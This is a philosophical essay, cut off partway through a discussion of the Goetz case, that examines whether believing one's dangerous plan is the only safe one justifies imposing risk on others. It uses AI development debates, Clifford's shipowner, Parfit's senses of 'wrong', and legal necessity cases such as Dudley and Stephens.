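# Does believing that your plan is the only safe one justify acting on it?

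## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Someone who makes a necessity claim argues that they may act on their plan, however dangerous, because it is the only available one that avoids a disaster. Defendants make such claims in criminal courts. Governments have made them to justify building weapons and attacking first, and some artificial intelligence companies make them to justify their own products. Anyone who makes a necessity claim is asking for an unusual permission to put other people in danger without their agreement, based on a prediction.

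In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes a passenger in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger says no. Häggström uses the scene to criticise AI companies that endanger people without asking them, but it is also useful beyond that dispute.

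Suppose the driver says nothing and accelerates. The probability is still 1% and the same four people are in the car, so the expected number of deaths is still 0.04. But the three passengers in the back have lost the chance to refuse, or to dispute the driver's estimate of the risk or his idea of what five minutes are worth. Risking his own life is largely his own business, but he is also risking theirs. Utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by the total good they produce, makes no moral distinction between running a serious risk for some gain and making someone else run it for the same gain. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* treats this as a weakness of the theory.

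Philosophers call what the driver does risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It is also unilateral action, because he acts on his own judgment and the effects fall on others who have not agreed. His passengers are the exposed people, those who would suffer the harm if he is wrong. They count as exposed even though they would also gain the five minutes if he is right.

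So far the driver has no necessity claim, since he loses almost nothing by waiting. He would have one if a passenger were having a heart attack and the only hospital were across the canal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity is in this second situation with respect to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and denies that there is any "risk-free baseline". In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and would have an average of 1,400 if superintelligence held death rates at those of healthy twenty-year-olds. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit is this high because 1,400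 is so much larger than 40. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument behind a necessity claim is this:

1. If the actor stays out, a disaster is likely.
2. If the actor goes ahead, the disaster is less likely.
3. No third option does better.
4. Therefore the actor may go ahead.

"Likely" here means likely enough to matter, and for a large disaster 20% is enough. The first premise often depends on the further claim that a worse actor will do the thing if this one does not, as in an arms race, though the heart attack example doesn't require it.

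When an actor has a rival, good grounds for thinking its own project is safer are not enough to establish the second premise. Suppose the rival's project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and the actor's has a 15% chance. If both projects go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85), or 32%. Going ahead lowers the danger only if it stops the rival's project, replaces it or makes it safer, and the actor needs to explain how that would happen.

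A third option is any course other than going ahead alone or staying out, such as joint restraint, delay or handing the decision to someone else. The third premise is that none of these is better, a claim about courses the actor has usually not tried. Bostrom's paper shows that including such options can change which course is best. The simple model above compares launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting while safety research continues, the best choice is a delay, typically of a single-digit number of years, if the starting risk is high enough.

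### An example with a third option

The figures in this table are inventions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Course | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The actor stays out | 20% |
| The actor goes ahead | 15% |
| The actor seeks joint restraint and succeeds | 5% |
| The actor seeks joint restraint and fails | 22% |

An actor who looks only at the top two rows will go ahead, and will be right about the first two premises. To include the other rows, let p be the chance that an attempt at restraint succeeds. The attempt carries a risk of 5p + 22(1 − p) = 22 − 17p percent, which is less than the 15% risk of going ahead when p exceeds 7/17, or about 41%. Attempting restraint is therefore safer than going ahead if it has a 50% chance of success, when its risk is 13.5%, but riskier if it has a 25% chance, when its risk is 17.75%.

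The 22% reflects a real worry that a failed attempt at restraint may leave everyone worse off than if nobody had tried, perhaps because the careful parties lost time while the careless ones did not. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If failure left the risk at 30%, restraint would need a 60% chance of success to be worth trying. If failure added no risk and left it at 20%, a one-in-three chance would be enough. Another assumption in the table is that an actor whose attempt fails can no longer go ahead. If it still could, at a slightly worse 16% risk, the threshold would drop to 1/11, about 9%. An actor who says there is no time to try for restraint is making a claim about how much worse a failed attempt would make things, and should be able to explain why.

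The actor's own conduct also affects p. Suppose p would be 50% if the actor publicly offered to stop and let others inspect its work, but 25% once the actor has started and its rivals have seen it start. Before starting, the actor had a better option than going ahead. Afterwards, it can truthfully say that restraint is now the more dangerous choice, but only because it started. Anyone judging the claim has to consider the chance of restraint as it stood when the actor could still affect it.

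Real cases do not come with a table of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice or coins that everyone takes to be fair. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a well-documented component as known, but an expert's estimate for a new type of component needs continual updating. A disaster that has never happened is more like the new component. In the example, even with no third option in view, the whole case for going ahead is a gap of five percentage points, and few people could honestly claim to estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster that closely.

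### From the lowest risk to permission

If all three factual premises are true, going ahead carries the lowest chance of disaster. The conclusion that the actor may go ahead also requires a moral premise, something like "one may impose a risk on people who have not accepted it if this makes disaster less likely than any other course would."

The totals alone cannot support that premise, though many people will find it attractive and some form of it may be right. The encyclopedia's entry describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so a rule of minimising expected deaths requires exposing the one person. A necessity claim can hide the same kind of transfer. In the example, the 20% risk might fall mainly on the actor's own citizens and the 15% risk mainly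 on their neighbours, who would still have grounds for complaint even though the total was lower.

Some philosophers start instead from a right not to be put at risk. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a right. If any chance at all is enough, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Nozick saw that a cut-off at some small probability looks arbitrary in a tradition that counts even the theft of a pin as a violation. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) reports that many philosophers accept such a right, and that attempts to define it precisely still run into well-known puzzles.

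The encyclopedia suggests that each person has a right of this kind that other considerations can override, and that it is hard to say when they do. Reciprocity is part of the answer. Drivers endanger one another, but each accepts the danger in exchange for being allowed to drive, so the risk is part of a fair system that benefits everyone. Jumping the bridge is not part of such an exchange. Neither are most necessity claims that depend on a rival premise, because the actor wants a permission that it would refuse to the rival. Those claims may still succeed, but the actor needs some other ground for overriding the right.

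Consent is the obvious candidate. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's surgery comparison because a patient agrees to an operation, whereas the world's population has not agreed to superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* similarly objected that the analysis leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's own preferences. Neither objection affects Bostrom's arithmetic, and he offers his models as only one view of the problem, but both are reasons not to read the models as permission.

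People can also easily stretch permission for one act to cover a series. A driver who jumps the bridge with a 1% chance of dying each time is more likely dead than alive after 69 jumps. Häggström argues similarly that if developers accept a 2% chance of extinction separately for each new AI system, extinction becomes more likely than survival within a few dozen releases.

### Belief, justification and excuse

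An actor relies on beliefs about the premises and may be wrong about any of them. A belief is sincere if the actor really holds it, whatever the evidence. It is reasonable if the evidence available to the actor supports it, by a standard the actor does not set. A taxi driver who has jumped the bridge twice may sincerely think it perfectly safe. However confident he is, his belief is not reasonable, because two successes are very weak evidence about a risk of one in a hundred.

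A justification makes an act permissible, while an excuse reduces or removes blame for an act that was still wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* notes that a plea of necessity can be understood as a claim either that the actor rightly chose the lesser evil or that the actor chose wrongly, but under such enormous pressure that nobody could fairly blame them for giving in. Duress is a clearer example of an excuse. An intruder threatens to shoot a householder unless the householder shoots someone else. If the householder obeys, we may understand why, but the victim's right to life still outweighed the householder's reasons.

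A justified act can still wrong someone. On one view in the same entry, a person who harms an innocent bystander because nothing else will prevent a much greater harm overrides the bystander's right but does not cancel it. On that view, even if the plan really is the only safe one, the people it puts at risk may be owed an explanation and perhaps compensation.

The distinction also affects what others may do. The legal encyclopedia article *Justification* explains that the law lets people defend themselves against an attacker who has only an excuse, such as insanity, but that a justified attack weakens their right to fight back. If the same holds for states, a government that accepts another state's justification gives up a ground for resisting it that it would have kept by granting only an excuse.

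Philosophers disagree about whether a person who acts on a reasonable but false belief is justified or only excused. Marcia Baron's *Justifications and excuses* (2005) defends the first view. Her opponents reply that whether an act was wrong depends on the facts, and that the actor's beliefs affect only whether the actor is to blame. Sincerity alone does not justify the act on either view. A good outcome also does not settle whether the act was justified. If officials send a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse and the bridge holds, most people would still say that they decided badly.

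In criminal law, a person is reckless if they knowingly take a risk without justification. Anyone who makes a necessity claim admits knowing of the risk, so the claim has to justify taking it.

### Three questions for an outsider

An outsider can put three questions to any necessity claim.

An assessment of how well founded the belief was has to cover each premise separately, because someone can have strong evidence that a rival is dangerous but little evidence about whether restraint would have worked. It also has to cover the whole period in which the actor carries on with the plan, because a belief that was reasonable at the start may stop being so when the rival drops out.

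When a driver takes a risk that nobody asked him to take, he estimates it and decides that it is worth taking, and he is also the one in a hurry. His estimate may be correct, but he set the standard it had to meet, and nobody without a stake in the answer has checked it.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting the people concerned by three roles that can overlap: being exposed to the risk, benefiting from it, and deciding on it. The taxi driver's passengers are exposed to the danger and gain the five minutes either way, but they decide only if he asks them and accepts their answer. If the taxi could land on the crew of the waiting ship, they would share the danger and gain nothing from the jump, and they would have no say if the driver consulted only his passengers.

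## The shipowner who sincerely believed his ship was safe

The best-known example of a sincere but unreasonable belief comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was not very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy, and their doubts make him unhappy. He thinks perhaps he should have it overhauled, at great expense.

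Before the ship sails, he talks himself out of these doubts. He tells himself that it has come through so many voyages and storms that it will surely come home from this voyage too. He trusts Providence to protect families who are leaving home to look for a better life, and he decides it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe, and he wishes the emigrants well. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

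Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. He accepts that the belief was sincere but says its sincerity does not help the owner, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

No disaster will follow if the ship stays in port, so the owner is not claiming that it has to sail. That makes the example simpler, because only the quality of his belief is in dispute. He decides whether the ship sails, he profits if it does, and insurance covers him if it sinks. The emigrants face the danger. They also gain a passage if all goes well, but they don't know about the doubts over the ship's safety, and some might have waited for another ship if they had known.

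The record of past voyages is the only reason the shipowner gives himself that is evidence about the hull, and it is weak evidence. A ship with a 3% chance of sinking on each voyage has about a 40% chance of completing thirty, so even thirty safe voyages would not rule out a serious risk. The ship was also younger on those voyages, and the doubts are about what age has done to it since.

### If the ship arrives safely

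Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many others safely. He says the owner would be just as guilty, only "not found out", because an act is right or wrong once it is done, and a lucky result cannot change that.

Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who takes the same road home and meets nobody, and the law punishes the first far more heavily. Yet the two drivers made the same choice, and neither controlled whether a child would step into the road. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two drivers deserve the same amount, and the shipowner deserves the same blame whether or not his ship sinks.

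Part of the disagreement disappears when we ask what the owner is guilty of. Only if the ship sinks is he guilty of many deaths and indebted to the bereaved families. But he made the decision on the same evidence and for the same bad reasons whether the ship sinks or arrives. Someone who thinks that bad outcomes add to blame can therefore still agree that a safe arrival would not have made the decision a good one. The outcome also can't settle whether he was permitted to send the ship, because he needed that permission before it sailed.

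A lucky outcome can also mislead people about the next case. In Clifford's second example, agitators on an island accuse the followers of a religion of stealing children from their guardians in order to convert them. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have learned this. Clifford then supposes that a better investigation proves the accused guilty. The agitators would say that they had been right and that people should believe them next time, but being right once on bad grounds is poor evidence that someone will be right again. A shipowner who never inspects his ships could build up a good reputation in the same way, as long as none of them sank.

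One might object that a belief harms nobody and that the owner's only fault was to send the ship without having it examined. Clifford agrees that he should have had it examined, however certain he was. Even a man who cannot shake off a belief can choose how to act, so strong conviction is never a reason to skip the inspection. But Clifford condemns the belief as well, because someone already convinced cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Many readers find that excessive, but they can reject it and still condemn the owner for skipping the inspection.

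Clifford also thinks that we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief. Anyone facing an unprecedented disaster will have to do this. Acting on stated probabilities is also more honest towards the people at risk. An owner who tells the emigrants that there may be a 5% chance of sinking, rather than that the ship is safe, lets them dispute the estimate or refuse the risk.

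### James's defence of believing without proof

The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe*, a lecture in defence of religious faith. He pointed out that we want our beliefs both to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. James thought that Clifford's strong preference for avoiding error was only a feeling. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

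James defended letting our feelings decide what we believe only for what he called genuine options. Both possibilities must seem real to the person choosing, and the choice must be unavoidable and momentous, for instance because the opportunity will not come again. When the evidence cannot settle such a choice, he argued, our feelings may and must settle it. Leaving the question open is also a decision, and it too risks missing the truth.

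James's argument does not help the shipowner, because a competent shipwright could settle whether the hull is sound, and the ship could wait in port until he had. The argument fits a necessity claim better, since the person making it will say that the choice cannot wait, that the stakes are enormous and that nobody can get better evidence in time. If all that is true, James is right that holding back is also a choice with risks.

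But whether the choice is forced depends on how the actor describes it. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a page of course notes on the lecture, points out that a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced. "Build the weapon now or don't" is forced in this way, because "don't" covers every alternative. "Build it or let a worse rival have it" is forced only if there is no third option. An actor who moves from the first description to the second has assumed that there is none, which is the premise that most needs evidence.

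James also limits the right he defends to believing "at our own risk", and says that his "own stake" gives him the right to choose which risk to run. A religious believer who turns out to be wrong has mostly lost something of their own. The shipowner is risking the emigrants' lives, and James doesn't explain why they should bear the risk of his hopes. His comparison with the general is odd here, since the soldiers would be the ones wounded. He ends by asking people not to veto one another's beliefs, but an emigrant can refuse to board without vetoing anyone's belief.

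James's most interesting argument is that some beliefs help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. Confidence cannot make a rotten ship safe, but it can affect a race between rivals, where the chance of joint restraint depends partly on whether an actor offers it or starts first. An actor who is sure that the others will refuse has no reason to offer. So where James's argument applies to a race, it favours trying for restraint over going ahead. Trust is still risky, because a passenger who resists alone may be shot, and a government that wrongly trusts a rival puts its own citizens at risk.

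### Right by the facts, the evidence or the actor's beliefs

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in his book *On What Matters*, distinguished three senses in which an act can be wrong. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions, which all start from the ordinary sense of "wrong":

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts.
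- It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we held the beliefs that the available evidence decisively supports, and they were true.
- It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our actual beliefs about the facts were true.

The table applies these definitions to four owners who all send their ships to sea.

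| The owner | By the facts | By the evidence | By his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks himself out of his doubts, and the ship is rotten | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Talks himself out of his doubts, and the ship is sound | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Pays for a careful survey, which misses hidden rot | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Thinks the ship is rotten and wants the insurance money, though a careful survey has correctly found it sound | Right | Right | Wrong |

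The magazine article discusses whether these are three senses of the word or one sense applied to different bodies of information. It describes problems with both accounts, but the four owners still differ under either one.

In an early draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit wrote that if someone's beliefs are unreasonable, "they cannot justify his acts". He also thought that blame should depend on the evidence the person had. Judged by the facts, Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child, but nobody can blame them because they could not have known what he would do.

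What a careful person should do depends on the evidence itself, and is not always the act most likely to be right by the facts. A medical case that the philosopher Frank Jackson adapted from Donald Regan shows this. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's version, which adds numbers. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs to choose from.

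| Choice | What Jill's evidence indicates | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% chance of a complete cure (worth 50), 50% chance of death (−100) | −25 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% chance of a complete cure (50), 50% chance of death (−100) | −25 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 |

The expected value for drug A is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100), which is −25. In fact A would cure John and C would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to give him A if we judge by the facts, but B if we judge by the evidence. She should give him B, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would cure him completely, so B is not the best choice by the facts.

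Now suppose that Jill has a hunch about drug A and grows surer of it without any new evidence. If she thinks the chance of a cure is q, she will put the expected value of A at 50q − 100(1 − q), or 150q − 100. This is more than 40 once q passes 14/15, about 93%. If she convinces herself that the chance is 95%, her beliefs support giving John drug A, and since A is the drug that works, she cures him. Her choice was right given both the facts and her beliefs. But on her evidence, she took an even chance of killing him to treat a skin complaint, and John would have good reason to change doctors if he found out.

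Delay and joint restraint often resemble drug B. They are certain to give up some of the possible benefit, and there is usually a bolder plan that would turn out better if everything went well. An actor who rejects them for that reason makes the mistake that Jill avoids.

Zimmerman takes Jill's case to show that the evidence-relative sense of "ought" determines what we ought to do. Smith disagrees and offers another case, in which a doctor, Harry, has a patient with a tremor. He can do nothing or give one of two treatments, and he has no idea how likely the possible results are. The worst result of doing nothing has a value of −30, which includes the loss of the use of a foot. The worst results of the treatments have values of −110 and −160, because with either one the patient could lose the use of a hand. A reliable senior colleague tells Harry that doing nothing does not have the highest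 expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. She argues that if Jill's case refutes the fact-relative view, then by the same reasoning Harry's case refutes the evidence-relative view and supports a rule of avoiding the worst possible result. Further cases could refute that rule too, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

This does not excuse the shipowner, who had evidence and suppressed it. But people facing an unprecedented disaster are often closer to Harry's position than to Jill's, since nobody can give them probabilities. Harry at least has one option whose worst result is milder than the others'. People who claim their plan is necessary usually say that every option could lead to the same disaster. If so, trying to avoid the worst possible result does not tell them which option to choose.

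### What the emigrants have reason to care about

The emigrants care most about the facts, because a sound ship will carry them across and a rotten one may drown them. Before the ship sails, however, people can act on the facts only through evidence. In a passage quoted in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter, 2012), Parfit says that we can ignore the fact-relative sense when deciding what to do. The emigrants can reasonably demand in advance only that the owner act rightly by the evidence. His confidence in a rotten hull does not make it any safer. His beliefs matter more when others judge him afterwards, because an owner who hopes for the insurance money is worse than one who has deceived himself.

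It also matters which evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes all the available evidence from the evidence available to the person acting. If the standard counted only the evidence the owner already had, he could meet it more easily by keeping every shipwright away from his ship, since he might then never hear a doubt. To protect the emigrants, the standard must also count what he could have found out at a reasonable cost.

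Suppose a ship carries 200 people and has a 5% chance of a hull failure that would drown them all, so the expected number of deaths is ten. A survey that catches four out of five bad hulls, and keeps those ships in port, would reduce that number to two. Saving eight lives in expectation is well worth the price of a survey, but the insured owner would have to pay for it without receiving any of the benefit.

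### Blame for not knowing

If the owner believed the ship was safe, he did not know he was sending people to their deaths, and ignorance of that kind would usually excuse him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls. Normally, John is to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing to her. The exception is when he is to blame for his ignorance.

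Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Smith (1983) divides such cases into an earlier "benighting act", which leaves the person ignorant, and a later wrong that they commit unwittingly. The shipowner's benighting act was stifling his doubts, and his later wrong was sending the ship. On the view Smith labels conservative, the owner's ignorance does not excuse sending it. Moderates treat it as a partial excuse. Liberals treat it as a full excuse and blame him only for stifling his doubts. Clifford sides with the conservatives, since he holds the owner guilty of the deaths.

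Suppose a second owner stifles the same doubts, but his ship burns in the dock before anyone boards. On the liberal view, he is exactly as blameworthy as the owner whose passengers drowned. People who think luck should not affect blame may welcome this result, but others will think it far too lenient on the first owner.

Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that blame for ignorance is much rarer than we suppose. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. That requires some earlier failure, such as not asking a question they should have asked. But if they did not realise that they ought to ask, we have to look for a still earlier failure that explains why. The search ends only when we find a moment when the person knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway, which philosophers call akrasia. According to *Tracing Culpable Ignorance*, Rosen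 concludes that we can hardly ever know that an act was culpable, because we can't be confident that such a moment occurred.

Clifford's shipowner may be one of the rare clear cases. He thought perhaps he ought to have the ship overhauled, and Clifford says he worked himself out of his doubts "knowingly and willingly". Many people who make necessity claims may never have had a moment like that. They may have joined a government or company where everyone already agreed about the danger and the plan, and it never occurred to them to ask for an outside inspection.

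FitzPatrick argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that a person can be to blame without ever knowingly doing wrong. People can be to blame for their ignorance if they had the ability and opportunity to learn better but failed to because they voluntarily exercised a vice, plausibly including arrogance. An arrogant shipowner might dismiss every warning without once thinking that he was doing wrong, and he would be to blame because he could have listened. This seems closer to how people judge each other in practice, though an outsider has to find out what the person could have learned and why they did not.

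Even if Rosen is right, his argument gives the actor only an excuse. It would show that we should hesitate to blame the owner, but the emigrants could still refuse to board, and the harbour authorities could still keep the ship in port.

### Whether higher stakes call for more evidence

Suppose two owners have identical old ships with identical papers. One ship will be towed out empty to be scrapped, and the other will carry 200 emigrants. Some philosophers hold that the papers could justify the first owner in believing his ship is sound without justifying the second, because more people will suffer if the second is wrong. This view is called moral encroachment. Its defenders developed it largely to address cases where someone uses statistics about a group to draw a damaging conclusion about an individual. According to the thesis *Moral Encroachment and Moral Reasons For and Against Withheld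 Belief*, the usual advice in high-stakes cases is to withhold belief and look for more evidence.

The main objection is that the number of passengers has no bearing on whether the hull is rotten. If the papers make it 98% likely that an old ship of this type is sound, they do so for both ships. Critics say that the stakes should affect what the owners do, not what they believe, so both owners should be 98% confident but only the empty ship should sail. If a rotten hull meant that everyone on board would drown, a 2% chance of rot would mean four expected deaths on the emigrant ship.

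A defender can reply that people rarely think in percentages. At some point they conclude that the ship is safe and stop checking, and the evidence alone does not determine when they have enough to stop. That seems right as a description of how people think, but the critics' version is simpler and gives the emigrants an honest figure for the risk. On either account, the second owner needs better evidence before he takes anyone on board.

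When an actor claims that its plan is necessary, people may die if it wrongly believes that the plan is safe or that it can safely wait. Moral encroachment therefore does not always favour staying out, but it does raise the standard of evidence for each premise, including the claims that a rival would be worse and that restraint would fail. People may be inclined to lower that standard instead. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people feel justified in believing morally desirable things even when they think they lack evidence for them. An actor who demands proof that restraint could work, but accepts much weaker evidence that its own plan is safe, treats doubts about the plan much as the shipowner treated doubts about the hull.

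## When courts accept a plea of necessity or self-defence

Unlike Clifford, who could decide what his shipowner believed, courts have to find out what a defendant believed and how good the grounds were. They then decide whether the defendant goes to prison, loses a job or pays damages. Judges and legislators have given different answers about how much a mistaken belief should count, partly because these consequences differ.

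### The killing of Richard Parker

In July 1884 four English sailors lost their yacht in a storm, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope, and took to an open boat. They had two small tins of turnips and no water. They caught a turtle on the fourth day, finished it on the twelfth, and ate nothing for the next eight days. Richard Parker, who was seventeen, lay helpless in the bottom of the boat, weak from hunger and from drinking seawater. On the twentieth day Thomas Dudley, with the agreement of Edwin Stephens, killed him with a knife. The fourth man, Brooks, had refused to agree, but all three survivors fed on the body. A passing ship picked them up four days later.

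In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found the facts and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. The findings, which Lord Chief Justice Coleridge recited, support most of the factual case for the killing. There was no sail in sight and no reasonable prospect of help. If the men had not eaten Parker, they would probably have died before the ship came, and he would probably have died before them. Few people who plead necessity get such support from a disinterested jury. But the jury also found that there was no greater necessity for killing Parker than for killing one of the men.

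The defence argued that a person may take an innocent life to save their own. Its best authority was Francis Bacon, who had written that a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself. Coleridge replied that this was not the law. He preferred the view of the seventeenth-century judge Sir Matthew Hale that people may kill to save themselves only if the person they kill is attacking them.

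Lord Coleridge's most famous objection was that the defence's principle "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity". Dudley judged that someone had to die and that it should be Parker, whom nobody asked. Parker was killed, and Dudley lived as a result.

A jury examined Dudley's reasons and accepted many of them, so he was arguably not the final judge. But the jury met in November, more than three months after Parker's death. A later trial can punish a bad judgment of necessity and perhaps deter the next one, but it comes too late to protect the person who dies because of the first. After a large enough disaster, there may be nobody left to hold a trial.

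Drawing lots would have met part of the objection. Each man would have had a one-in-four chance of dying, so nobody could have called the killing necessary while knowing he would gain from it. Dudley proposed lots the day before the killing, but Brooks refused and nobody put the idea to Parker. An American court had once suggested that sailors should choose by ballot before throwing passengers overboard. Coleridge found this a strange ground for the decision, because he thought the sailors had no right to throw anyone overboard.

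He also argued that the killing might have been pointless, since a ship might have come the next day or not at all. But a ship came on the fourth day, and the three men it found alive would probably have died without the killing. The objection about who decides is much stronger, because it applies even when the killing saves lives.

The unabridged report of Coleridge's judgment, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, ends with an argument from Grove, another of the judges. If no ship had come, the same reasoning would have allowed two of the survivors to kill the third, and then the stronger of the last two to kill the weaker. Three men could lawfully have been killed to give a fourth a chance of rescue. As with the taxi driver who keeps jumping the bridge, a permission that looks tolerable for one act can also allow a whole series of them.

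The judges found both men guilty of murder and sentenced them to death. Coleridge admitted that judges sometimes have to set rules they could not keep themselves, and said that if the law seemed too severe, mercy was a matter for the Sovereign. The Crown then commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment. This was roughly the result an excuse would have given the men, but they had no right to it, and others in their position could not rely on receiving the same mercy.

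### Imminent peril and no legal way out

Courts have been readier to accept necessity for lesser crimes. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a crew who were smuggling more than thirty tons of cannabis from Colombia to Alaska. Their ship got into difficulty off Vancouver Island, and they brought the cannabis ashore because, they said, they were afraid the ship would capsize. The court held that necessity can excuse a crime on three conditions:

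- The actor faces an imminent peril.
- There is no reasonable legal alternative to breaking the law.
- The harm the actor causes is proportionate to the harm avoided.

Justice Dickson, who wrote the main judgment, insisted that this was only an excuse. He did not want judges to approve a crime because it had better results than obeying the law. But he thought it unjust to punish people who had no real choice. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the crew had a legal way out.

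The same court applied the conditions strictly in *R v Latimer* (2001). Robert Latimer, a Saskatchewan farmer, had killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and was in constant pain. She was due for another operation, and he could not bear the thought of it. The judges found that he met none of the conditions. Tracy's pain was not an emergency, he could have sought better pain relief or care outside the home, and her death was grossly disproportionate to the suffering he wanted to prevent. He received a life sentence with no parole for ten years. Like Coleridge, the judges said that any mercy would have to come from the Crown.

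Under *Latimer*, defendants must honestly believe, on reasonable grounds, that the peril is imminent and that no legal alternative exists. The court judges proportionality for itself, whatever the defendant thought. The peril must also be about to happen and virtually certain, not merely foreseeable or likely. The plea would therefore fail for someone who feared a 20% chance of disaster some years from now.

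Requiring the danger to be imminent can be too strict. If a dam will probably burst next month and tonight is the last chance to relieve the pressure, waiting until the collapse is imminent would be too late. The best reason for the requirement is that a distant danger leaves time to find a third option and to discover that the forecast was wrong. Anyone who wants to act early should have to show that more time will not help in either way.

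### Careless judgments of necessity

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, does not require the harm to be imminent. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the law against the offence is meant to prevent. The defence is not available where legislators have already dealt with the situation or clearly meant to exclude the defence. The actor's belief matters to whether the act was necessary, but the actor does not decide which harm is greater. The drafters thought that even a killing could qualify, for example when someone floods a farm and drowns the people on it to save a town, which Coleridge would have called murder.

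The section also covers actors who judged the necessity carelessly. Suppose a man misreads a gauge and floods the farm to save the town, which was never in danger. If he took proper care, his act is still justified. If he was negligent, meaning he missed a serious risk of error that a reasonable person would have noticed, he loses the defence to any crime that requires only negligence. A jury could then convict him of negligent homicide, but not of murder. If he knew he might well have misread the gauge, he was reckless, and the jury could also convict him of manslaughter.

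Actors who were reckless or negligent in creating the emergency lose the defence in the same way. This matters when an actor enters a race and then says, truthfully, that stopping has become too dangerous. The rule seems fairer than accepting or rejecting the whole plea, because the seriousness of the conviction depends on how careless the actor was, and it removes the advantage of not checking whether the act is necessary.

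Climate protesters have tested the requirement that no legal alternative exists. In 2016 Ken Ward broke into an oil pipeline site in Washington State and closed a valve. The trial judge would not let him plead necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In 2019 an appeal court reversed the conviction, because Ward had offered evidence that years of lawful campaigning had failed and was entitled to put it to a jury. A federal appeal court had taken the opposite view in *United States v Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters against American policy in El Salvador. It held that people who break a law to protest against a different policy can never plead necessity, because they can always petition Congress. That rule is too broad, since a legal option that cannot work in time is not a real alternative. But failing to persuade voters does not by itself mean that campaigners have run out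 of legal options. Ward would also have had to show that closing one valve for a few hours helped to avert the harm.

### Goetz and the need for a reasonable belief

In self-defence, unlike necessity, the defendant harms someone they believe to be an attacker. If that belief is mistaken, the person harmed is innocent, as Parker was.

In December 1984 Bernhard Goetz was riding the New York subway when one of four youths told him to give them five dollars. Goetz drew an unlicensed revolver and shot all four, paralysing one of them, Darrell Cabey. None of the four had shown a weapon. Goetz told the police he had been sure they had no gun, but that he had been mugged before and feared they would maim him.

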